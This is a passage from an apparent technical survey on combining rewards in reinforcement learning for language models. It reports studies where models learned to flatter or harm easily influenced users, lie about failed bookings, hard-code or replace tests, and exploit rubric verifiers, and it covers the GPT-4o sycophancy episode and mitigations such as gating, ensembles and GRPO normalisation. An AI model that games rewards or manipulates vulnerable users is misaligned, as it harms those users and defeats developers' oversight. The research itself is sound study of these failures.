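Easier training problems also made cheating less common. When the model could solve 49% of the problems at the start, only six of the ten runs without a detector ended in cheating, and doubling the length of training barely changed the result. All these experiments used one small model. The researchers knew the loopholes in advance, so they could label every case of cheating exactly, which developers of larger systems usually cannot do.

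### When the trusted signal covers other prompts

A trusted reward may also apply to only some of the prompts. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, they collected conversations, then trained the model towards the highest-rated 1/16 and away from the lowest-rated 1/16.

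The experiments used four settings. In one, users discussed personal problems such as addiction or anger with a chatbot. In another, the chatbot tried to make a booking with a tool that always failed. In the third, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, and in the fourth, they asked for political opinions. When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned to encourage drug use, lie about bookings and endorse extreme political views.

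The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy setting "gameable", meaning these users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement. The other 98% preferred sound advice. The model learned to tell the two groups apart from notes about each user's character and behaved badly only with the gameable ones. For example, it gave sensible help to a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff when the notes described him as open to feedback, but told him to shout more often when they described him as easily influenced by the chatbot.

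Even if a safety score fell from 100 to 0 for these 2% of users, the average over all users would fall by only two points. In a later test, half of the users were gameable, and the notes differed only in whether a user liked red or blue. The model learned to use that difference instead.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by adding safety data to every round of training. The data consisted of existing human comparisons between better and worse answers. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though they improved the model's scores on standard safety tests.

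| Test | Before training | After training on user ratings | After training on user ratings and safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy when answering questions | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Sycophancy when giving feedback | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Toxic text | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

A developer relying on these tests would have concluded that the model trained with safety data was safer than the original. When 2% of users were gameable and training included no safety data, the scores were about the same as before training.

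If a share s of the training data is safety data, the objective is roughly a weighted sum, as it was for DeepSeek-R1's two sets of queries:

s × (safety score on safety prompts) + (1−s) × (user rating on therapy prompts)

Each answer affects only one of the two terms, so a model that can tell the prompts apart can maximise both by being careful on the safety prompts and flattering gameable users in therapy. This is the best policy for every s between 0 and 1. The therapy prompts have no trusted term to offset the user rating, so w is effectively 1 there, however much safety data the developers add. In Safe RLHF, by contrast, every answer received both a helpfulness score and a safety score.

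Safety data can still protect behaviour on other prompts if the model carries its behaviour over from one kind to the other. Suppose a model has to behave the same way on both kinds. Careful behaviour scores 1 on safety prompts and 0.4 with gameable users, while indulgent behaviour scores 0 and 0.9. Careful behaviour has the higher total when the share of safety prompts, s, is above 1/3. A share of 75% would be more than enough in this example, so the weak effect in the experiment suggests the model learned to treat the two kinds of prompt differently.

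Developers still mix in safety data at a fixed share. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for a model later used as a teacher, in which 5% of the data was safety tasks. Refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% relative to their earlier level, but compliance with harmless requests fell by 10.5%. A later training stage reversed about half of the rise in refusals and most of the fall in compliance. A small share of safety data can therefore change behaviour on the kinds of request it covers, but these figures do not measure behaviour on other kinds.

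### Where filtering helped

Williams and colleagues had more success when they applied a trusted judgement to the same conversations that users rated, using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful ones before training. This often reduced harm, though none of the four versions was clearly best. When users were considering a harmful action, filtering made the model less likely to encourage them, though it still sometimes did. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying that a booking had succeeded, but the model began to talk users out of booking instead, for example by suggesting that a ballet might be too slow for them. GPT-4o-mini often failed to detect this, even though it was shown the failed booking and told to look for deception.

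In the therapy and political settings, the filter identified most harmful conversations, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. Among those cases, the training method still favoured the ones that users rated most highly.

Wong and colleagues got a similar result with perfect labels. In the coding setting, they removed every answer that passed by cheating, rather than penalising it, and four of the ten runs still ended in cheating. Some of the remaining answers replaced the tests but also solved the problem, or replaced the tests and still failed, so training could still reinforce replacing the tests.

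The conflict between user ratings and safety also depends on the setting. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the four settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the users were gameable. In the therapy setting, larger models exploited gameable users less (the rank correlation with size was −0.84). Larger models exploited them more when users asked for advice about harmful actions (0.81) or for political opinions (0.72).

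In the therapy setting, some safe answers also earned high ratings, for instance through a warmer tone. Larger models often found these answers, so they could raise E without giving up much T. Eshuijs and colleagues also used a training method that compares several answers to the same prompt, which makes it harder for a model to learn behaviour it rarely produces. Williams and colleagues' method selects the most extreme conversations from a larger pool, so a rare harmful answer has a better chance of influencing training.

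All of this evidence comes from simulated users. Williams and colleagues accept that some features of their settings are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails, but they argue that the result matters if even a small minority of real users reward harmful answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began training on real users' ratings in an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

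The company states that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and more recent data. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that together they had weakened the main reward signal. It says user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

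OpenAI did not publish the weights of the rewards, say what the main reward measured or explain how the changes weakened it. It also did not publish ablations, experiments that remove one change at a time to measure its effect, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings, the other changes or a combination. Adding a reward can weaken an existing one even if nobody lowers its coefficient, because the old reward then makes up a smaller share of the total. OpenAI's account is consistent with this but does not confirm it.

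In the medical assistant example, two changes that are harmless alone can cause a sudden shift together. Suppose developers start with w = 0.30, where the gentle policy has the highest sum, and each change raises w by 0.07. Either change alone gives w = 0.37, and the gentle policy still has the highest sum. Both together give w = 0.44, where the agreeable policy has the highest sum, and accuracy for patients with a mistaken belief falls from 80 to 50.

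OpenAI's pre-release checks missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The company judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data the new reward used, so a model that had learned to please users would probably do well. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and decided to trust the users' response. It has since said it will add such tests and treat problems of this kind as reasons to block a release.

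### Rubrics that leave qualities out

Some developers replace a single rating with a rubric, a list of specific criteria for each prompt. A language model, called the verifier, marks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better verifier prevents reward hacking. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three stronger models then checked the answers against the same rubrics.

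Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria for medicine and 76% for science, while the strong verifier agreed on 92% in both fields. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria on which an answer had newly gained credit and measured the share that all three panel members rejected.

| Verifier | Rejected share, medicine | Rejected share, science |
|---|---|---|
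| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Both verifiers made similar mistakes, such as giving full credit to an answer that met only one of two required conditions, but the weak one made about seven times as many. The score it gave kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the model trained with the weak verifier lost a quarter of its gains after step 200, while the one trained with the strong verifier kept improving to the end.

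But a strong verifier can only check what the rubric contains. Using the rubrics to compare medical answers, the panel of three judges preferred the model trained with the strong verifier to the original on 85.8% of prompts, but when they compared overall quality without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

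The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to what an answer should include, such as a fact or a warning, and only 8.6% to whether its claims were true or it avoided something. A model could therefore get a higher reward by writing longer answers with more claims, much as in the biography experiment. The share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for things to include, and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for truth and things to avoid. A quality that no criterion measures has a weight of zero, so it can fall to any level without lowering the reward.

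The stronger verifier still reduced the fall in overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once and did not vary the rubrics' balance to test whether it caused the decline. The judges of overall quality were also language models, which may share blind spots or dislike long answers more than patients would. The researchers suggest adding criteria for specific faults, giving more weight to the existing ones, or updating the rubrics during training. A later paper, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), tests causes on the verifier's side more directly by building known biases into the verifier and observing how they lead to hacking.

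## Normalisation, and ways of combining rewards other than adding them

The weight assigned to a reward can differ from its effective weight in training. Developers train many language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which rescales rewards before using them. On some prompts, this gives an exploitable reward with a weight of 0.01 the same influence as one with a weight of 1.

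### How a weight cancels

GRPO draws a group of answers to one prompt and gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (answer's reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

Training favours answers with positive advantages. Suppose the reward is (1−w)T + wE and every answer in the group has the same T. Subtracting the group's mean reward removes T and leaves w times the difference between each answer's E and the mean E. The standard deviation of the reward is also w times that of E, so dividing by it cancels w. The table shows this for four correct answers.

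| E | Reward minus mean, w = 0.01 | Reward minus mean, w = 1 | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.015 | −1.5 | −1.34 |
| 2 | −0.005 | −0.5 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 1.5 | 1.34 |

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) states that multiplying a reward by any positive number does not change its standardised values. In practice, developers add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The constant in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) is 0.0001, so w would have to be about that small to halve these advantages.

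The weight also cancels when every answer is wrong, which helps to explain the experiment in which Li, Woo and colleagues rewarded negative numbers. If a model gives 16 wrong answers to a hard problem and only one is negative, that answer gets an advantage of 3.87 for every positive w. The weight still matters on problems where T varies. If half the answers are correct and positive and the rest are wrong and negative, the correct ones get an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1 for any w below 1/2.

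Dividing by the standard deviation never changes the order of the answers to one prompt, but it changes how much each prompt counts. On prompts where only the exploitable reward E varies, GRPO divides by w times the standard deviation of E. On prompts where mostly the trusted reward T varies, it divides by about 1−w times the standard deviation of T. If the two standard deviations are equal, this increases the influence of the first kind of prompt relative to the second by a factor of about (1−w)/w, which is 9 at w = 0.1. A habit that is rewarded on hard problems, such as adding a minus sign, can then spread to problems the model could have solved.

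Conflicting rewards can also cause trouble. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that negative covariance between rewards can push their shared standard deviation towards zero. For example, if T falls by one point for every point E rises, equal weights give every answer the same total, and GRPO magnifies any small random differences to a standard deviation of one. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for a single reward, that the minimum error in GRPO's update on a prompt is inversely proportional to the reward's variance on that prompt.

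A reward on a large scale can also dominate the others. In a three-reward example in *CorrGRPO* (2026), one reward supplies about 91% of the variance, so it largely determines the number by which GRPO divides all three. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into programs, warns that high-variance rewards can dominate even if the others have substantial weights.

### Normalising each reward separately

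*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposed standardising each reward within the group before applying the weights, then adding the results and normalising the totals across the whole batch of prompts. For the four correct answers above, T contributes nothing and E contributes w times its standardised value. At w = 0.01, the largest advantage before batch normalisation is 0.0134, much smaller than the advantages on prompts where T varies. Batch normalisation divides every total by the same number, so it keeps this proportion. The weight cancels again only if T is constant on every prompt in the batch.

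GDPO was designed to address a different fault. Suppose one of two answers satisfies neither of two pass-or-fail rewards. GRPO gives the answers advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other answer satisfies one reward or both, while GDPO doubles them to −1.41 and 1.41 if it satisfies both. *BalCapRL* (2026), which concerns image captions, proves more generally that GRPO cannot distinguish trade-offs with the same total. That is not a fault in itself, since a weighted sum is supposed to treat equal totals as equally good.

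Separate normalisation also has a drawback, because it measures differences between answers in group standard deviations instead of points. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are correct, and E is 0.01 for one wrong answer and 0 for the other 15. In an equally weighted sum, that wrong answer scores 0.005 and each correct answer scores 0.5. After separate normalisation, the wrong answer gets −1 for T and 3.87 for E, while each correct answer gets 1 and −0.26. The wrong answer then ranks first unless w is below about 0.33, and the safe-weight formulas no longer apply because they depend on the range of E in points. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) raises a similar concern about agents trained for caregiving. With safety as one of five normalised rewards, an unsafe run with a goal score of 8 could get a higher advantage than a safe run with a goal score of 5.

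GDPO usually beat GRPO in tests, though often by a small margin. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. Averaged over five runs, accuracy rose from 17.9% to 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO, and correct formatting rose from 4.7% to 76.3% with GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO. They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which keeps the reward weights as written. Accuracy was 29.3%, but the model never produced the right format, so leaving out the division does not reliably fix the problem.

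### Paying the second reward only for correct answers

In another experiment, the same researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn. Cutting its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, by less than 1.5 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference.

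They then tried a gate, which pays the length reward only if the answer is correct.

| Training | Accuracy on AIME | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, plain sum | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, plain sum | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, gated length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, gated length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the plain sum, both methods shortened answers but reduced accuracy. Adding the gate more than recovered the lost accuracy with GDPO, but with GRPO accuracy stayed below that of the original model. With both methods, more answers exceeded the length limit when the gate was used. The gate also made the effect of changing the length weight steadier.

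A gate removes the incentive to give a short wrong answer, but it can still lower average accuracy. Suppose a long attempt at a problem succeeds 40% of the time and a short one 30%. If a correct long answer earns 1 point and a correct short one earns 2, the long attempt averages 0.4 points and the short one 0.6, so the short attempt earns more even though it is less likely to be correct.

Gating limits how much accuracy can be lost. If the bonus for a correct answer is at most v, a policy with accuracy p receives an expected reward between p and (1+v)p, so the policy that maximises the gated reward has at least 1/(1+v) of the best possible accuracy, or at least half when v = 1. If the system can choose its behaviour on each question independently, this bound holds for every question, including the hardest. Maximising a plain sum T + vE, with E between 0 and 1, can reduce accuracy by up to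 v, which is all the accuracy available on any question where the best chance of success is below v.

### Ranking answers within correct and incorrect groups

A gate gives every wrong answer the same reward, so the model learns nothing from a group in which all the answers are wrong. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called HERO that still provides a learning signal in such groups. A rule-based verifier first sorts the answers to a prompt into correct and incorrect. HERO then rescales the reward model's scores within each set, so that incorrect answers score between −α and α and correct ones between 1−β and 1+β. If α and β are both 0.05, the best incorrect answer gets 0.05 and the worst correct one gets 0.95, however highly the reward model scored the incorrect answer. The two ranges stay separate only if α + β is below 1. The paper's definition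 allows larger values, but its main experiments use 0.05 or 0.1.

HERO therefore prevents exploits of the reward model from lifting an answer the verifier rejects above one it accepts. It does not prevent exploits among accepted answers, such as padding a correct solution with reassuring phrases. GRPO's rescaling makes this worse. If all answers to a prompt are correct, their rewards lie between 0.95 and 1.05, but dividing by the standard deviation gives them the same spread as the rewards in any other group. The narrow ranges limit the reward model's influence only in groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers.

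HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely. The paper defines this weight as a multiplier on the reward, but a multiplier shared by a whole group cancels in GRPO just as w does, so it can only work if training applies it after normalising. The researchers report that the weighting raised average accuracy on easily checked problems from 60.8% to 62.0%.

They compared HERO with single rewards and plain sums by training Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems that the verifier could check. The last column gives results on HardVerify-Math, a set of problems whose answers are hard to check by rule.

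| Reward | Easily checked problems | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4% | 57.2% |
| Verifier only | 58.3% | 61.0% |
| Sum, 0.1 on the verifier | 57.6% | 60.2% |
| Sum, 0.5 on the verifier | 58.7% | 61.4% |
| Sum, 0.9 on the verifier | 55.9% | 60.4% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 73.2% |

In the results for the sums, the paper labels the last column only "hard-to-verify", but HERO's score there matches its HardVerify-Math result. The best sum was slightly better than either reward alone, and HERO was well ahead of all three sums. Its advantage was less consistent on OctoThinker-8B, a weaker model, where HERO scored 28.4% on HardVerify-Math after the same training, compared with 31.6% for the verifier alone.

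The verifier did prevent a serious failure. When Tao and colleagues trained on the reward model alone, using problems the verifier could not check, the average reward rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH500, a standard test, fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero by step 150.

On 750 answers to hard-to-check problems, the best rule-based verifier accepted no wrong answers but recognised only 68% of the correct ones. HERO would rank the other 32% below every accepted answer. The reward model's scores can still rank them above the answers that really are wrong. In the experiments, grading rejected answers helped more than grading accepted ones.

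### Keeping violations below the average

Liao, Zhang and colleagues, in *RLMR*, applied a weaker rule to creative writing. A reward model scores the quality of each text, and a validator checks requirements such as a word limit. The method subtracts a penalty from every text that breaks a requirement, and makes the penalty just large enough to put all of them below the group's average. With n texts, of which k break a requirement, the penalty must be at least

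(n × highest score among violating texts + n × γ − sum of all scores) / (n − k)

where γ is the required distance below the average. In the paper's example, three texts score 8, 8 and 3, the second breaks a requirement, and γ is 1. The penalty is (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4, so the scores become 8, 4 and 3. Their average is 5, and the violating text is exactly 1 point below it.

A fixed penalty may be too small for a high-scoring text that ignores the word limit, but this penalty grows with the text's score. Every violating text gets a negative advantage, so training never reinforces it. In the example, though, the violating text still ranks above the poor text that followed the rules, which could not happen under HERO. The method also needs at least one compliant text to compare with. If every text in a group breaks a requirement, the method discards the group, so the model gets no training on the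 requirements it fails most often.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-32B. Claude Sonnet 4 judged writing quality, while ComplexBench and IFEval test whether a model follows instructions.

| Reward | Writing quality | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.14 | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Writing quality only | 7.05 | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Requirements only | 5.73 | 83.9% | 82.8% |
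| Average of the two | 7.13 | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 79.0% | 86.7% |

RLMR beat the plain average on all three tests. However, when Liao and colleagues removed the step that discards uninformative groups, RLMR lost about three quarters of its lead in writing quality, so the penalty accounts for only part of that lead. RLMR also beat the average on three other models, except on ComplexBench with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, where RLMR scored 52.4% and the average scored 53.9%. The validator in these experiments was a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, so any text it wrongly accepted would escape the penalty.

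### Multiplying by a detector's confidence

Gates can also be gradual. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, multiply the reward by a detector's confidence that the answer is genuine:

gated reward = reward × confidence^γ

With γ = 2, an answer keeps 81% of its reward if the detector's confidence is 0.9 and 4% if the confidence is 0.2. The detector, called the Auditor, reads the reward model's internal activity. The researchers first train it against a second language model, the Hacker, which learns to earn high rewards without being caught. They then freeze the Auditor and use it to train the final model.

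The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means passing visible tests by tricks such as hard-coding the expected outputs.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reward | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
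| Ordinary reward with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Gated reward | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The gate removed most of the added sycophancy and kept nearly all the gain in helpfulness. Code gaming was still almost five times as common as before reinforcement learning.

The Auditor can work despite some errors. For sycophancy it misclassified 6.8% of genuine answers and 8.6% of exploits, but among answers with high rewards, genuine ones kept 82% of their reward on average and exploits only 6%. At those averages, an exploit would need about 13 times the raw reward of a genuine answer to come out ahead. That margin is large if rewards are bounded, but if they are unbounded, an exploit's reward can always be high enough to overcome it. Raising γ widens the margin but also lowers the reward for genuine answers.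 The best value of γ was 2 for sycophancy and 3 for code gaming.

Multiplication also requires positive rewards. If an ordinary answer has a raw reward of −1 and an obvious exploit has −2, multiplying the exploit's reward by almost zero raises it above the ordinary answer's. A reward model fitted to comparisons has no natural zero, so developers have to choose one that keeps rewards positive.

The greater risk is an exploit that the Hacker never found. Beigi and colleagues argue that an Auditor trained against a deliberate adversary can withstand ordinary training, but its skill depended on which exploits it was trained on. It scored 0.84 at detecting code gaming when trained on code gaming, but only 0.58 when trained only on sycophancy; guessing would score 0.5. The method also needs access to the reward model's internals, and the researchers say it may miss failures caused by faults in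 the human preference data.

### The mean and the minimum of several reward models

Before these gates, researchers tried to make the exploitable reward itself more robust by training several reward models. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues suggested using the average or the minimum of several rewards. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested both on language models.

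An average is an equally weighted sum, so one faulty reward model can distort it. Suppose five reward models each give an honest answer 1 point, and an exploit gets 10 points from one of them and −0.5 from each of the other four. The exploit's average is 1.6, which beats the honest answer, but its minimum is −0.5, well below the honest answer's 1. To get a high minimum, an exploit has to score well on every model. The minimum is conservative, though, because one model that underrates a good answer is enough to give it a low score. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average penalises disagreement between the models without making the result depend on a single model's score.

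Coste and colleagues used a setup like that of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and ensembles of five smaller models. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement between people. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers, they found no over-optimisation when they used the ensemble's minimum score or a variance penalty, but they did find it when they used the average score with the reversed labels.

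Under PPO, the minimum reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the final model noticeably worse.

The five models were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds, so they could all learn the same error, and taking the minimum does not protect against an error that all of them make. This may be why later comparisons found that ensembles helped less, as in the sycophancy results above, although that ensemble used the average. Taking the minimum also makes most sense when every score estimates the same thing. To take the minimum of a correctness check and predicted approval, developers would first have to put the two on a common scale, as they do for Chebyshev scalarization.

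### Training for the worst plausible reward

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) take the minimum over a much larger set of rewards. They assume only that the true reward has a correlation of r with the proxy on the behaviour of a reference policy. Many rewards satisfy this, and they can differ widely on behaviour that the reference policy rarely shows. Max-min training looks for the policy with the highest worst-case score across these rewards.

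The researchers solved the inner problem exactly. If the proxy has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, the true reward improves on the reference policy by at least

r × P − √(1−r²) × √(χ² − P²)

Here P is the new policy's average proxy reward, and the improvement is measured in standard deviations of the true reward. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of (new probability / reference probability − 1)² over the reference policy's behaviour. It grows very quickly when the new policy makes behaviour common that was rare under the reference policy.

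For example, suppose the reference policy uses an exploit once in a million cases and the new policy uses it once in a hundred. The exploit has a proxy reward of 100, and otherwise the policies are the same. P is then about 1 and χ² about 100, so with r = 0.4 the guaranteed improvement is 0.4 − 9.1 = −8.7. Max-min training would reject this policy. A KL penalty on it would be small, since the KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats.

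The trusted part of this method is the reference policy and the assumed correlation. The bound fails if the new policy does anything that the reference policy never does, because the data then places no limit on how bad the true reward could be. The method can also be too cautious, since the worst reward in the set may be absurd. To reduce this excess caution, a second version considers only weighted sums of known features, such as speed and commuting time in a traffic simulation. It did better when the researchers had chosen the right features, but lost some of its advantage when the true reward depended on others.

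Liu, Sun and Zheng tested five environments, including traffic control, pandemic policy and RLHF. Their max-min policies had better worst-case rewards than an earlier method that penalises χ² but relies on a single proxy, and were still competitive on the true reward. The better worst-case rewards are roughly what one would expect, since the policies were trained for the worst case. In a fairer test, they sampled 1,000 possible rewards at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic tasks, and the max-min policies generally had higher and steadier averages. In the RLHF task, an ensemble of reward models improved only slightly on the reference policy.

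Developers still have to choose r without knowing the true reward. The researchers tried several values for each task and settled on values from 0.3 to 0.9. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r.

### Thresholds with a priority ordering

If developers can measure T and know how much of it they need, they can set that amount as a threshold. Thresholded lexicographic ordering, which Dornheim (2022) describes in *gTLO* as a popular nonlinear method, compares options on T first but treats every value above the threshold as equal to the threshold. It uses E only to break ties. If no option reaches the threshold, it chooses the one with the most T.

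In the medical assistant example, a threshold of 80 for average accuracy leaves the plain and gentle policies tied, so the ordering selects the gentle one for its higher approval. With a threshold of 4, the ordering also selects policy C from the earlier three-policy example, which no weighted sum could select. No amount of E can make up for T below the threshold, so developers do not need to know how large an exploit's reward might be. However, once T reaches the threshold, the system has no incentive to raise it further.

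The ordering is reliable when it compares whole policies. Reinforcement learning often applies it one step at a time, and chance events can then lead to a bad policy. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) shows this with a small game called Space Traders. A ship must deliver goods to another planet and return with the payment as quickly as possible, while keeping at least an 88% chance of success. It can choose from three routes each way.

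| Route | Chance of success | Average time out | Average time back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100% | 12 | 10 |
| Direct | 90% | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85% | 0 | 0 |

The best fixed plan is to go out directly and come back indirectly, which succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 on average (the ship makes the return trip only if it survives the first). A step-by-step learner first chooses the route back from the far planet. The indirect and direct routes both succeed more than 88% of the time from there, so it picks direct, which is faster. It then picks the indirect route out, because going direct both ways would succeed only 81% of the time and teleporting out would be worse. The resulting plan also succeeds 90% of the time but takes 19.9 on average, so the best fixed plan dominates it.

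The learner mistakenly uses its risk allowance on the way back, without accounting for the possibility that it might be more useful on the way out. Giving the learner its past rewards as input does not help, because every ship that reaches the far planet has received the same reward for success by then, which is zero.

Vamplew and colleagues discuss several remedies. Requiring success in every episode would force the ship to take the indirect route both ways, which takes 22 time units. The ship could instead choose at random between two plans at the start of each trip: teleport out and return indirectly, or take the indirect route both ways. This can succeed 90.25% of the time and take 13.2 time units on average. Methods that evaluate and adjust the whole policy avoid the local choices that cause the problem. A language model that receives one score for a finished answer also avoids the problem,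 but an agent that takes many actions with uncertain results could face it.

### The case for a plain sum

Most developers still add their rewards, for good reasons. Vamplew and colleagues observe that existing algorithms work on a weighted sum without modification, because it can be computed one step at a time. For the same reason, it has no equivalent of the Space Traders problem. It also needs no detector, threshold or assumed correlation, each of which can be wrong.

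A second reward can also speed up learning. If every answer to a hard problem fails the correctness check, T provides no learning signal, but a reward model may still give the closest attempt the highest score. In the experiments above, plain sums often worked moderately well. Adding the correctness and format rewards improved both correctness and format in the tool-calling task. Averaging the rewards for writing quality and compliance raised Qwen2.5-32B's writing score by a point, while its score rose slightly on one instruction-following test and fell slightly on the other.

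The case for a weighted sum is strongest when the added reward is bounded and its weight is small. HERO is close to such a sum, with w of about 0.09. When α and β are 0.05, its reward is T plus 0.1 times the reward model's score, minus a constant, where the score is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 among answers with the same T. Any fixed score with the same range and weight would also keep every correct answer above every incorrect one. It would lower accuracy only on questions where the chance of success is small enough for the bonus to outweigh it.

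GRPO complicates this advice, because the extra reward is most useful for learning on the prompts where its weight cancels. Developers can preserve a small weight by normalising the rewards separately, though a rare difference in E may then have too much influence. They can also leave E out whenever T is the same for all answers in a group. This prevents E from determining the update on those prompts, but the model then learns nothing from the problems it always gets wrong.
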